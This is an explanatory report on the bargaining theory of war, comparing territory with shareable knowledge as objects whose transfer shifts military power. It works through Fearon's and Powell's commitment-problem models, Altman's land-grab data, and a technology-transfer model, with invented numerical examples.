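# Knowledge versus territory as objects of bargaining that shift power

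## Why can a coming shift in power lead to war?

States sometimes bargain over things that will change how strong each of them is the next time they bargain. Strategic territory is the classic example, since a state that gains a mountain pass also gains a better chance of winning a later war. Military technology can have the same effect. Theorists worked out the standard account of this problem with territory in mind, but knowledge differs from territory in ways that may matter a good deal. A state that hands over a weapon design keeps its own copy, cannot take back the one it gave away, and may see the receiver improve on it. Whether those differences make preventive conflict (a war or a limited strike begun now to avoid a weaker position later) more or less likely depends on why a coming shift in power would cause a war at all.

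Explanations usually start with the bargaining model of war, which treats war as a costly failure to reach a deal that both sides would have preferred. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) describe how this model displaced an older view of states as simply seeking victory, and they take its adoption by widely used textbooks as confirmation of the change.

### The puzzle

War is destructive, and both sides know this before it starts. Both would therefore do better to adopt at once whatever settlement the fighting would eventually produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that most explanations of war give reasons why fighting might look attractive to a state, but don't explain why the two states failed to reach a settlement without fighting.

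In his example, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Alternatively, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each player, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both. Fighting would leave them with $60 between them, so they have $40 to gain by agreeing. This $40 is the bargaining surplus, which is the amount to be divided minus the total the two sides could secure by fighting.

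If state 1 would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two sides c1 and c2 (measured against the value of the stakes), then both prefer any division that gives state 1 a share between p − c1 and p + c2 to fighting. This range exists whenever war costs anything. Fearon's result requires a true probability of victory, states that don't enjoy gambling, and stakes that can be divided finely.

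Fearon thought that stakes that may not divide, such as a throne or a holy site, were a weak explanation for war, because states can add money or link other issues. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), went further and argued that indivisible stakes don't explain war even in principle. Suppose a territory must go whole to one side. A lottery could give each state the same chance of getting it as a war would, without the destruction, so a better deal than war still exists. But the loser of the lottery has no reason to hand the territory over.

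That leaves two explanations. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to bluff about them, so each can misjudge which deals the other would accept. The second is the commitment problem.

Powell takes commitment problems seriously partly because he finds the standard private-information models hard to square with 1939. In those models, a state that knows exactly what its adversary wants always prefers conceding it to fighting, however large the concession. But as Britain became more confident about what Hitler wanted, it became less willing to give it to him. Powell admits that this argument rests on a judgement about what would have happened under full information, which nobody can check. Still, it's a reason to ask whether two states that know everything about each other might fight anyway.

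### Promises that nobody can enforce

A commitment problem arises when both sides would prefer some deal to war, but at least one of them will later have reason to break the deal and nobody can prevent that. States normally face this problem because no court or police force has authority over them. But it causes war only in particular circumstances, the most important of which is a coming shift in power.

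Suppose a rising state's chance of winning a war is about to grow, and its declining neighbour's is about to fall. While the rising state is still weak, it would gladly promise its neighbour generous terms for ever in return for peace. But once it is stronger it can demand more, and the neighbour will concede rather than fight a war it expects to lose. Both states can foresee this, so the declining state discounts the promise and may decide to fight while its chances are still good.

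A coming shift in power can lead to war without dishonesty or a desire for conquest. In Fearon's version, the two states understand each other's aims perfectly and both dislike war. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. Fearon illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to take Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over it because the United States relied on oil. Fearon also points out that the declining state has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not fall, and it would have no need to fight now.

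It is less clear how often this happens. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but he is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia could in principle have promised restraint in the Balkans, but the promise was so plainly unenforceable that there was no point in making it. But German leaders also seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that fear of decline probably made German leaders more willing to risk war, but did not cause the war alone.

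### How large a shift is too large?

Powell turned this reasoning into a condition that one can calculate with. Two states divide a pie of size 1 in every period, without end. Each puts a weight δ (the discount factor, between 0 and 1) on the next period compared with this one, so the whole stream of pies is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). Either state can go to war at any time. The winner takes the entire stream, less a fraction d that the fighting destroys. If state 1 would win with probability p, then fighting is worth

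M1 = p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) to state 1, and

M2 = (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) to state 2.

State 1 is the rising state, and its probability of winning a war will be p + Δ from the next period on.

1. State 2 can secure M2(now) by fighting today, so state 1 has to offer at least that much to keep the peace.
2. State 1 can give up the whole of today's pie, which is worth 1.
3. State 1 can also promise a share of the future, but only up to a limit. From the next period it can get M1(next) by fighting, so nobody will believe a promise that leaves it with less. That leaves at most B − M1(next) for state 2, which is worth δ[B − M1(next)] today.
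4. The best credible offer is therefore 1 + δ[B − M1(next)]. State 2 prefers war if M2(now) is larger than this.

Since 1 + δB is the same as B, the condition for war becomes M2(now) > B − δM1(next). Subtracting M1(now) from both sides and rearranging gives Powell's inefficiency condition:

δM1(next) − M1(now) > B − [M1(now) + M2(now)].

War follows when the one-period shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus. The shift is measured by what state 1 can get through fighting.

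Putting in the values of M1 and M2 reduces this to (1 − d)[δ(p + Δ) − p] > d. For very patient states, with δ close to 1, it simplifies to

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys a tenth of the pie (d = 0.1), a rise of more than about 11 percentage points in state 1's chance of winning is enough for war. If war destroys a quarter (d = 0.25), the rise must exceed about 33 points. A rise from 40% to 55% is therefore enough for war in the first case but not in the second.

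An invented case shows when the deal fails. Let p = 0.3, d = 0.1 and δ be close to 1, and count all payoffs as averages per period. State 2 can get 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 by fighting now. Suppose state 1's win probability is about to rise to 0.5. State 1 could then get 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 by fighting, so the most it can credibly leave for state 2 is 0.55, and state 2 attacks now. If the rise is only to 0.4, state 1 can credibly leave 0.64, which is just enough to prevent the attack. In both cases, the two states would do better under a permanent split of, say, 0.65 to state 2 and 0.35 to state 1 than by fighting before the rise, but state 1 would not stick to that split after the larger rise.

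If the states are less patient, with δ = 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, the rise has to exceed about 0.16 rather than 0.11 to cause war, because state 2 then cares more about today's pie, all of which state 1 can hand over.

The threshold also depends on how one models the cost of war. Fearon uses a fixed, one-time loss instead of a fraction of the pie, and his condition for war is δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)², where p1 and p2 are the rising state's win probabilities before and after the shift and c is the declining state's cost. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches zero, so almost any rise is enough. Powell explains that a one-time loss becomes trivial next to an endless stream of benefits. He suggests it may be more natural to assume that war destroys a fraction of the benefits, which keeps it costly however patient the states are. Claims that even tiny shifts cause war may therefore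 depend on how they model its cost.

The condition has two limits. It compares the surplus with the shift in a single period, so a rise of the same total size spread over many periods may pass peacefully. It also leaves out another possible reason for preventive war, the expense of deterring a rival indefinitely, which Powell treats separately. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State that an indefinite burden of deterring the Soviet Union might oblige the United States to consider starting a war at the best moment it could choose. He seems to have believed that deterrence would work, but he worried about what it would cost.

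### Appeasement and reassurance

The condition applies whatever the source of the shift in power. Powell shows that the same inequality explains why bargaining breaks down when the shift comes from faster economic growth, from passing up the advantage of striking first, or from a concession that makes the other side stronger.

The source of a large, rapid shift in power does affect how often we should expect it to lead to war. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises work with Alexandre Debs which finds that most such shifts come from a state's own military investment. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the state expects them to attack, so it doesn't invest and peace holds. Preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about what the state is building. This seriously qualifies Powell's result, which assumes that the shift will happen whether or not anyone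 wants it to.

When the two states bargain directly over a source of power, the bargaining can take two forms.

In the appeasement case, a state that could fight now (state 1) demands the object, and the state that holds it (state 2) decides whether to concede or fight. The concession creates the shift in power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, in large part because it expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon offers this as a possible example of the commitment problem, and notes that private information also played a part. His later model, from 1996, shows that a state can often concede land in small slices without war.

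In the reassurance case, a rising state offers to share or give up sources of its own power, reducing the coming shift so that the declining state does not attack. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, models two states that negotiate over territory and, separately, over the resources that decide who would win a war. War never happens in his basic model, however large the expected shift. By giving up resources now, the rising state removes its ability to exploit the declining state later, which makes its promise not to do so believable.

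Chadefaux's examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States had announced a navy "second to none", and Britain could expect to fall behind. The treaty capped the fleets of five powers, and the United States scrapped ships it had built and others still under construction. It's hard to say how much danger of war this removed, since Britain and the United States might well have stayed at peace without the treaty. Chadefaux replies that hindsight makes the rivalry look milder than it was.

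Chadefaux's result weakens when the state also values the source of power for its own sake. A rising state may not be willing to slow its economic growth to calm its neighbours, and Chadefaux shows that war can return if the two sides also weigh the future differently. He lists knowledge among the capabilities that a state typically cannot give up, but he thinks this problem is less serious than it sounds because a state can reduce the material forces that its knowledge makes effective.

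The two cases need separate treatment because the same property of an object can have opposite effects in them. For instance, an object that is easy to transfer helps a rising state reassure its neighbour but makes appeasement more dangerous for the giver.

### Four properties of the object

In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), the economist Paul Romer calls a good rival if its use by one firm or person precludes its use by another, and excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it. A field is rival, but a design is non-rival because a firm that builds a second factory and hires a second workforce doesn't need to design the product again.

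Rivalry depends only on technology, whereas excludability also depends on law and on measures such as encryption, so a non-rival good can be excludable. Romer's theory of growth is about goods of this kind. In his model, a patent stops others from making the inventor's product but not from reading the patent and learning from it, so a design is only partly excludable. A state that keeps a weapon design secret can hope to stop others from both building the weapon and learning from the design, for as long as the secret lasts.

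The other two properties matter for bargaining between states. An object is irrecoverable if the giver cannot take it back. It is compounding if having more of it now leads to larger additions later. Romer's model contains a simple form of compounding, in which the number of new designs is proportional to the number of existing ones, so the same engineers produce twice as many new designs if they start with twice the knowledge. Romer says that he assumed this proportionality partly for convenience, and that his theory cannot settle whether research opportunities will run out.

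| Property | Idealised piece of land | Idealised design |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Yes: what one state holds, the other lacks | No: both can use it in full |
| Excludable | Yes, by guarding it | Yes while secret, and only partly once others can study it |
| Irrecoverable | No: an army can retake it | Yes: the receiver keeps what it has learned |
| Compounding | No: the area is fixed | Yes: it speeds up further research |

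These are deliberately simplified types. In practice, territory can hold factories and people whose output later adds to a state's power, and technology depends partly on skills that exist only in trained people. Romer treats such skills as rival because a person can't be in two places at once.

If states bargain over a design instead of land, three quantities in Powell's condition can change. The first is the size of the power shift, Δ, which depends on how much the object adds to the receiver's chance of winning and how fast. The second is the bargaining surplus, which may grow if both states can use the object at once and shrink if fighting destroys less of what they value. The third is the value of fighting, M1 and M2, which also enters the surplus, so changing it affects both sides of the inequality. Powell assumes that the winner of a war takes the whole pie, which is true of a particular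 object only if the winner can take it from the loser.

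## What does the standard model predict when the object is land?

Powell's condition takes the coming shift in power as given, but in the appeasement case the state that demands the object also chooses how much of it to demand. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models this case with territory. In the model, the state giving up land usually doesn't fight at the start, even though each concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. It concedes a little at a time, and in some cases it disappears without a war.

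### The game

Two states hold all the territory between them. State 1 has a share x and state 2 has the rest, 1 − x. The same steps repeat in every period:

1. State 1 announces a new division. It can ask for more land than it has, or offer some of its own.
2. State 2 either accepts the division or goes to war over it.
3. If state 2 accepts, each state enjoys its share for that period, and they start the next period from the new division.
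4. If state 2 fights, the winner takes all the territory for ever and the loser gets nothing from then on. The war also costs the states c1 and c2, once.

State 1's chance of winning depends on the land it held in the previous period, because land takes time to turn into military strength. Fearon suggests treating the demand as a fait accompli, a military grab that the other side must either accept or fight to reverse. If state 2 attacks immediately, state 1 has had no time to exploit the new land, but if state 2 waits, state 1 enters the next period stronger.

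The function p(x) gives state 1's probability of winning a war when it holds a share x of the land. It rises from 0 with no land to 1 with all of it, and Fearon starts by assuming it is continuous, with no sudden jumps. Both states know all of this and put the same weight δ on the next period. State 1 has an extreme bargaining advantage because it makes every offer and state 2 can only accept or fight.

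### How much state 1 can demand

Suppose that state 2 values land in proportion to its size, and write x_old for state 1's share in the previous period. For state 2, fighting now is worth

(1 − p(x_old))/(1 − δ) − c2.

Accepting a new division x is worth

(1 − x) + δ[(1 − p(x))/(1 − δ) − c2].

Here 1 − x is the land that state 2 keeps for this period. The amount in square brackets is what fighting would be worth to it in the next period, at the new odds. State 2 can expect that much and no more, because it can always fight then, and state 1 will again take as much as it can without provoking a fight.

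State 1 therefore demands the x that makes the two amounts equal:

(1 − p(x_old))/(1 − δ) − c2 = (1 − x) + δ[(1 − p(x))/(1 − δ) − c2].

The right-hand side falls as x rises. If p(x) is continuous, it falls without jumps, so some x leaves state 2 indifferent between accepting and fighting. This x can be smaller than state 1's current share, in which case state 1 has to give up land to keep the peace. State 1 would rather make this demand than start a war, because state 2 gets only what it would get by fighting and state 1 keeps everything the war would have destroyed.

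Fearon proves that war never happens in this game if p(x) is continuous, land can be divided into arbitrarily small pieces, and neither state is risk-seeking. State 1 still can't commit to stop making demands, but it controls the size of each shift in power and can keep it small enough that state 2 prefers another period of peace to war.

### Salami tactics

The simplest case is p(x) = x, where a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. The equation then reduces to

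x = x_old + c2(1 − δ)².

State 1 takes an extra slice of the same size, c2(1 − δ)², in every period. Fearon calls this salami tactics, a term he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling.

A made-up example shows why state 2 accepts this. Let c2 = 2 and δ = 0.9, and let each state start with half the land. The whole territory yields 1 per period, so holding it forever is worth 10. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to state 2. If state 1 demands 0.52 of the land, state 2 keeps 0.48 this period, and fighting next period will be worth 0.48 × 10 − 2 = 2.8, or 2.52 today. Accepting is worth 0.48 + 2.52 = 3, the same as fighting now, so state 2 accepts. If state 1 demands 0.53, accepting is worth only 2.90 and state 2 fights.

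So state 1 takes 0.02 in each period, and by Fearon's formula state 2 ceases to exist after 25 periods. Given his payoffs, state 2 should give up sooner. When state 1 holds 0.8, a war is worth 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0 to state 2, which is no better than ceasing to exist. State 1 could then demand all the remaining land in the 16th period. Fearon recognises that a small enough state will prefer to give up its remaining land without fighting, but his formula seems to put that point too late.

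If land did not affect military power, and state 1's chance of winning stayed at one half, state 1 would demand an extra c2(1 − δ) = 0.2 at once and then hold 0.7 for ever. When land does affect power, state 1 needs ten periods to reach 0.7, because state 2 resists concessions that will weaken it later, but state 1 then keeps taking land. The total value to state 2 is the same in both cases, since 0.3 per period for ever is worth 3 and so is the shrinking share, provided that state 2 gives up in the 16th period. In this example, the effect of land on power changes when state 2 loses its territory and whether it survives, but not how much its whole future is worth to it at the start.

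The slices get larger if war would do more damage to state 2, and smaller if the states are more patient. With δ = 0.95 and the other numbers unchanged, each slice is 0.005 and, by the formula, eliminating state 2 takes 100 periods.

State 1's steady advance also depends on its making all the offers. When p(x) = x, neither state ever prefers war to keeping the current division forever, so the military situation gives no reason for the border to move either way. Fearon finds that the bargaining procedure then decides the outcome. If state 2 made the offers, it would gradually gain territory instead.

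Small states sometimes fight wars they are almost certain to lose, as Poland did in 1939 and Chechnya in 1994. Fearon regards this as a puzzle for his model. He suggests that such a state may want to build a reputation, hope for help from another great power, or have leaders whose incentives differ from those of its citizens.

### Offence and defence dominance

The long-run result depends on how much extra land adds to a state's chance of winning. International relations scholars use "offence dominance" for conditions where attacking and taking territory is relatively easy, and "defence dominance" for conditions where it is hard, but they have not agreed on a precise definition. Fearon uses the slope of p(x) around an equal division. Offence dominates if a small gain in land there brings a larger gain in the chance of winning, and defence dominates if it brings a smaller one.

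He works this out for the linear function

p(x) = ½(1 − b) + bx,

with limits at 0 and 1. Offence dominates when b is above 1 and defence dominates when b is below 1. Solving the indifference equation again gives a division at which state 1 has no reason to change its demand:

x* = ½ + c2(1 − δ)/(1 − b).

Divisions other than x* move towards it under defence dominance and away from it under offence dominance. The table shows invented cases with δ = 0.9 and c2 = 0.5.

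| Slope b | State 1's starting share | Its share one period later | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (defence dominant) | 0.30 | 0.327 | State 1 holds 0.60 |
| 0.5 (defence dominant) | 0.80 | 0.782 | State 1 holds 0.60 |
| 2 (offence dominant) | 0.40 | 0.397 | State 1 shrinks to 0.05 |
| 2 (offence dominant) | 0.50 | 0.503 | State 2 disappears |

With b = 0.5, a state with 30% of the land wins a war 40% of the time. Because its odds of winning exceed its share of the land, it can extract concessions. But each concession raises its odds by only half as much as its share, so its share eventually catches up. Concessions end in a rough balance of power from almost any starting point.

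With b = 2, a state with 40% of the land wins only 30% of the time. It has to appease its stronger neighbour even though it is the one making the offers, and every concession weakens it further. If state 1 starts with 40% of the land, it is nearly eliminated, while if it starts with 50%, state 2 is eliminated. The tipping point is 45%, so a small difference in starting shares decides which state survives.

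These results don't depend much on who makes the offers. Fearon considers any procedure in which both states can fight in every period, and looks only at peaceful sequences in which the border never reverses direction. He also requires that each state would prefer war to living permanently with some of the possible divisions. If defence dominates and the starting shares are not extreme, all such sequences lead to roughly equal divisions. If offence dominates and the shares start out unequal enough, they all lead to the elimination or near-elimination of the weaker state. If offence dominates and the shares start out roughly equal, the outcome still depends on the procedure.

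Fearon predicts from this that periods of offence-dominant technology should leave fewer and larger states, and that periods of defence dominance should make it easier for regions to break away. If nuclear weapons make defence dominant among the major powers, as many scholars have argued, existing states should face more pressure to break up. He admits that he is taking some liberty in applying a two-state model to a world of many states.

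### When a small piece of land changes everything

State 1 can avoid war in this game because it can choose a slice small enough for state 2 to accept. That may be impossible if p(x) jumps, so that even a sliver of land greatly changes the odds. Fearon gives the example of two capitals with a river halfway between them. Each state has a strong defence while it holds its own bank, but a state that crosses the river can conquer the other quickly. Mountain ranges, lines of border fortifications and strategic ground such as the Golan Heights could have the same effect. Chadefaux extends the idea beyond land and gives a state's first nuclear weapon as an example of such a jump.

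For a jump to cause war, one of the states must also be dissatisfied, meaning it would rather fight than live with the current division forever. If state 1 values land in proportion to area, it is dissatisfied only if p(x) > x + c1(1 − δ).

An invented case shows how small the jump can be. Let δ = 0.9 and c1 = c2 = 1, and suppose that state 1 holds half the land but would win 65% of the time. Fighting is worth 0.65 × 10 − 1 = 5.5 to state 1, while half the land for ever is worth 5, so state 1 is dissatisfied. Fighting is worth 0.35 × 10 − 1 = 2.5 to state 2. Now consider what happens if state 2 gives up a sliver:

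- If the odds stay at 0.65, state 2 keeps about 0.5 in this period and can get 2.5 by fighting in the next, which is worth 2.25 today. The total is 2.75, so it concedes.
- If the odds jump to 0.70, fighting will be worth only 2 in the next period, or 1.8 today. The total is 2.3, so state 2 fights now.

The break-even point is about 0.68, so a jump of roughly three percentage points is enough for war. Yet both states would rather accept a permanent division that gave state 1 anything between 0.55 and 0.75 than fight. State 1 can't commit to such a division, because after crossing the line it could demand more. Fearon shows that if one state is dissatisfied and the states are patient enough, a jump of any size is enough for war.

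This threshold is so low partly because land is the only thing the states can exchange. If state 1 could add a single payment worth 0.2, state 2 would accept the jump to 0.70. But if crossing the river made victory certain, state 1 would have to pay state 2 about 2, twice what the whole territory yields in a period. State 1 couldn't afford that, and state 2 wouldn't believe a promise to pay later. Side payments can therefore prevent war over a minor jump but may not be enough for a decisive one.

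Something similar happens when land comes in indivisible parcels. In the earlier case where p(x) = x and each slice was 0.02, suppose the smallest parcel were 0.05. State 2 would refuse to give it up, since accepting would be worth 2.70 and fighting 3. State 1 wouldn't start a war either, because half the territory forever is worth 5 and fighting is worth 5 minus its costs, so the border would stay where it is. War would occur only if one state were dissatisfied and the other thought the smallest possible concession too dangerous.

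Fearon thinks this helps with an old argument about whether imbalances of power cause wars. Diplomats have long said they do, and critics have asked why the weaker side doesn't simply offer concessions. In his model, the weaker side does, unless the concession itself would greatly weaken it. The problem arises when a state's odds of winning a war don't match its share of the land. In the river case, two equally strong states that each hold half the land can live in peace, but if one becomes better at turning resources into military power, it may become dissatisfied with a border that neither can safely move.

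### States that value the future differently

Fearon assumes that the two states are equally patient. Chadefaux drops this assumption in a two-period version of the game and finds that war can happen even when p(x) is continuous, but only if p(x) is steep enough that a modest loss of land causes a large loss of power. The danger is greatest when the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one.

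In an invented case, a patient state weighs both periods equally and its impatient neighbour cares only about the present. The patient state makes the offers. It holds 80% of the land but would win a war only 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each side 0.05.

1. The impatient state can get 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 by fighting now. It places no value on promises about the next period, so it wants at least 35% of the land today.
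2. The patient state would have to reduce its own share from 0.80 to 0.65. Suppose that this lowers its chance of winning from 60% to 40%.
3. In the second period it could then keep only 0.45, which is 0.40 plus the 0.05 that its neighbour would give up to avoid war. Its total from peace is 0.65 + 0.45 = 1.10.
4. Fighting at once gives it 0.6 × 2 − 0.05 = 1.15, so it fights.

If the neighbour had also weighed both periods equally, it would have accepted less land now in return for more later. The patient state could have kept about 0.71 in the first period (if its odds change evenly between the two shares) and about 0.54 in the second, for a total of 1.25, which is better than war.

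It's hard to say how often this matters in practice. Chadefaux suggests that autocratic leaders may be more patient than democratic ones, which would make a declining autocracy and a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. But he points out that a state's patience is hard to observe, and that this explanation would be difficult to separate from others, such as the tendency of democracies not to fight each other.

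He also considers a state with neighbours on both sides. If it gives land to one to keep the peace, it becomes weaker against the other. When that loss is large enough, it may prefer to fight. The model is very simple, since it rules out alliances and assumes that the two outer states never deal with each other. But it depends on the basic fact that a state that gives away land has less to use against everyone else.

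### Are real land grabs small?

If Fearon is right, states should usually take land in small pieces and their victims should usually let them. The most relevant data come from the political scientist Dan Altman. His 2017 research note, *By fait accompli, not coercion*, counts 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, in which a state simply took territory, and reports that they far outnumber gains made by threatening a rival. Its opening example is Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Russia occupied the peninsula without first threatening to attack unless Ukraine handed it over, and gambled that Ukraine would not go to war, which is close to Fearon's picture of a demand.

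Altman's newer data cover 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice about his book *Taking Territory* from his former institute at Dartmouth, summarises the results. Before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas. Large conquests have since become less common, and states more often seize a small region and try to avoid war. The Economist, writing about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, reported from Altman's data that violent bids for territory, excluding small islands and unpopulated areas, had fallen from roughly one a year to almost none.

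Modern land grabs are mostly small, as the model predicts, but this supports the model less than it seems to. Even if land had no effect on power, a state that wanted to avoid war would take only as much as its rival would give up without fighting. The model's distinctive prediction is that the same state will make a series of seizures, each made easier by the last, and a count of small grabs can't show whether that is happening.

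States' motives for seizing land also fit the model poorly. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that the material or ethnic value of disputed land largely fails to explain why states have tried to seize it since 1945. They think states more often take territory to be seen taking it, and that military officers' career ambitions often motivate the attempts. If so, many of these places would add little to anyone's chance of winning a war, and the logic of appeasement would hardly apply to them.

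Small seizures do sometimes lead to war. Altman finds that miscalculated faits accomplis sparked many of the wars since 1945. In Fearon's basic game, state 1 never miscalculates, because it knows how much state 2 will tolerate. The data therefore suggest that uncertainty about the other side's limits is an important cause of wars over small pieces of land. They don't show how often states fight because they fear a stronger rival later. The model with a continuous p(x) also doesn't explain the large wars of conquest before 1945.

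### What the model assumes about land

Several of Fearon's results come from features of territory that he builds into the game with little comment because they are obviously true of land.

A concession transfers land from one state to the other, so the state that makes it loses the use of that land and some of its chance of winning a later war.

War can settle who holds the land, so state 2 can accept a concession today knowing it could still fight to recover everything tomorrow, even if the odds are worse. Peaceful transfers are also reversible, because p depends only on how much land a state held in the previous period. If state 1 returns a province, it also gives back the power that came with it.

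The military value of a parcel doesn't grow over time. A state with 52% of the land has the same chance of winning a war whether it acquired the last 2% a year ago or a century ago. State 1 gets stronger only by acquiring more land, and each acquisition requires a new demand that state 2 can refuse. State 1 can therefore keep each increase in its power small enough to avoid a war.

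## What changes when the giver keeps what it gives?

Unlike a state that cedes a province, a state that shares the design of a better gun keeps what it gives. We can see how much this difference matters by replacing land with knowledge and keeping the other assumptions the same. War can still settle everything, a later war can still recover what the giver conceded, and the knowledge doesn't improve after the transfer.

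No published bargaining model of war seems to treat the disputed object as non-rival. The closest model is of a technology race in which neither side can attack. Neither Powell nor Fearon applied his conditions to copied knowledge, so doing that here is an adaptation, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

### Copying compared with ceding

Suppose a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two sides' combined strength. The giver has a strength of 60 and the receiver 40, so the giver would win 60% of the time. If the giver cedes land worth 10 units of strength, both sides have 50 and its chance falls to 50%. If it instead lets the receiver copy knowledge worth 10 units, the strengths become 60 and 50, and its chance falls only to 60/110, or about 54.5%. The drop is smaller because copying strengthens the receiver without weakening the giver.

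| Amount transferred | Giver's chance after ceding land | Giver's chance after copying knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.571 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.545 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| More than 20 | Keeps falling, towards 0 | Stays at 0.50 |

The receiver can't copy more than the giver knows, so copying can at most make the two equal, which happens once the receiver has copied the whole difference of 20. This assumes that the receiver has no strength that the giver lacks. If it has one, copying can take it past the giver.

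Because the giver loses less, it is less willing to fight over a demand. Under Powell's condition for very patient states, war follows when Δ(1 − d) > d. If the receiver demands ten units of land at once, Δ is 0.10, and the giver fights if war would destroy less than about 9% of the pie. For a copy, Δ is about 0.055, and the threshold falls to about 5%. If war would destroy 7%, the giver would fight over the land but let the receiver have the copy.

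But the receiver can respond by asking for more. In Fearon's game with δ = 0.9, suppose war costs the giver 2, and the giver holds 60% of the land and would win 60% of the time. Fighting now is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 to the giver.

- If the receiver demands land, the giver will concede two units. It keeps 0.58 this period and can get 3.8 by fighting in the next, which is worth 3.42 today, for a total of 4.
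- If the receiver demands knowledge, the giver keeps its full 0.60 this period and will let the receiver copy about 3.8 units before it would rather fight.

The giver ends up with the same total value whether it keeps or loses what it gives. If it keeps a copy, the receiver raises its demand until the giver is no better off than it would be at war, so the receiver gets all the benefit of the giver keeping its copy. This follows from Fearon's assumption that the receiver makes all the offers. A giver with some bargaining power would keep part of the benefit. The risk of war doesn't change, since Fearon had already shown that there is no war when the receiver can choose the size of its demand.

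Non-rivalry matters more when the object comes in one piece. If the smallest possible concession is worth three units, the giver won't cede it as land, because that would leave it with about 3.90, less than the 4 it can get by fighting. It will agree to let the receiver copy it, because that leaves it with about 4.04.

Ceding land raises both the receiver's share of the land and its chance of winning a war, while copying knowledge raises only its chance of winning. In the example, a receiver that has copied all 20 units holds 40% of the land and would win half the time. By Fearon's test it is now dissatisfied, meaning that it would rather fight than live with the border, if war would cost it less than 1 (a tenth of the whole territory's value). Before the transfer, it was satisfied whatever war would cost. A giver that shares knowledge to avoid a war may therefore face a demand for land afterwards.

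### When better technology multiplies resources

In the table, a unit of knowledge adds the same amount to anyone's strength, but much technology doesn't work like that. For example, a better rifle is worth more to a state with a million soldiers than to one with a hundred thousand.

Suppose that the giver has one unit of resources and technology that makes each unit count three times. The receiver has three units of resources, and its technology makes each count once. Both have a strength of 3, so each would win half the time. If the receiver copies the technology, its strength rises to 9 while the giver's stays at 3, and the giver's chance of winning falls to 0.25. The giver would have to cede 60% of its resources to reduce its chance by the same amount.

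Once both states have the same technology, it cancels out, and the giver's chance of winning equals its share of the resources. This isn't much of a threat to a large advanced state with a small backward neighbour. If the giver has three units of resources and the receiver one, sharing the technology cuts the giver's chance from 0.90 to 0.75. A small state that relies on better technology to hold off a larger one has far more to lose, and copying can be more dangerous to it than ceding a good deal of land.

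### A rival that chooses how much to arm

A state decides how much of its output to spend on arms, though this report has so far treated its strength as following automatically from what it has. New technology may change that decision on both sides. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models this choice for two countries, a technology leader and a technology laggard. The technology is dual-use, meaning it makes a country better at producing both weapons and civilian goods.

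Each country has one unit of resources, which its technology turns into α1 units of output for the leader and α2 for the laggard, with α1 larger. There are two stages:

1. The leader says whether it will share its technology and the laggard says whether it will accept. The transfer happens only if both agree.
2. Both countries decide at the same time how to split their output between guns and butter.

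With probability σ there is peace, each country consumes its own butter, and the guns are useless. With probability 1 − σ there is conflict. All the butter then goes into one pool, and each country gets a share equal to its share of the guns.

If peace were certain, neither country would arm, and the leader would not mind sharing, because it would lose nothing by it. When conflict is possible, two things happen as the laggard's technology improves. It can make more butter, which enlarges the pool that the leader may win a share of. It can also make more guns. Which effect wins depends on how far behind the laggard starts, and the dividing line is

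α0 = α1(1 − σ)/(3 + σ).

If α2 is above α0, both countries make butter and the same number of guns, (1 − σ)(α1 + α2)/4 each. The richer country doesn't arm more because any butter that either country gives up to make a gun would have gone into a pool that both fight over, so each gives up the same amount by making a gun. Better technology for the laggard then leads both to arm more without changing the balance of power, and the leader gains more from the extra butter than it loses by making more guns.

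If α2 is below α0, the laggard makes only guns, because it is so poor that it does better by fighting for the leader's butter than by making its own. Any improvement in its technology goes entirely into more guns and adds nothing to the pool, so the leader loses.

The table works through their formulas for α1 = 3 and no chance of peace (σ = 0), so that α0 = 1.

| Laggard's technology α2 | Leader's guns | Laggard's guns | Total butter | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
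|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.40 | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 2.18 | 1.35 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

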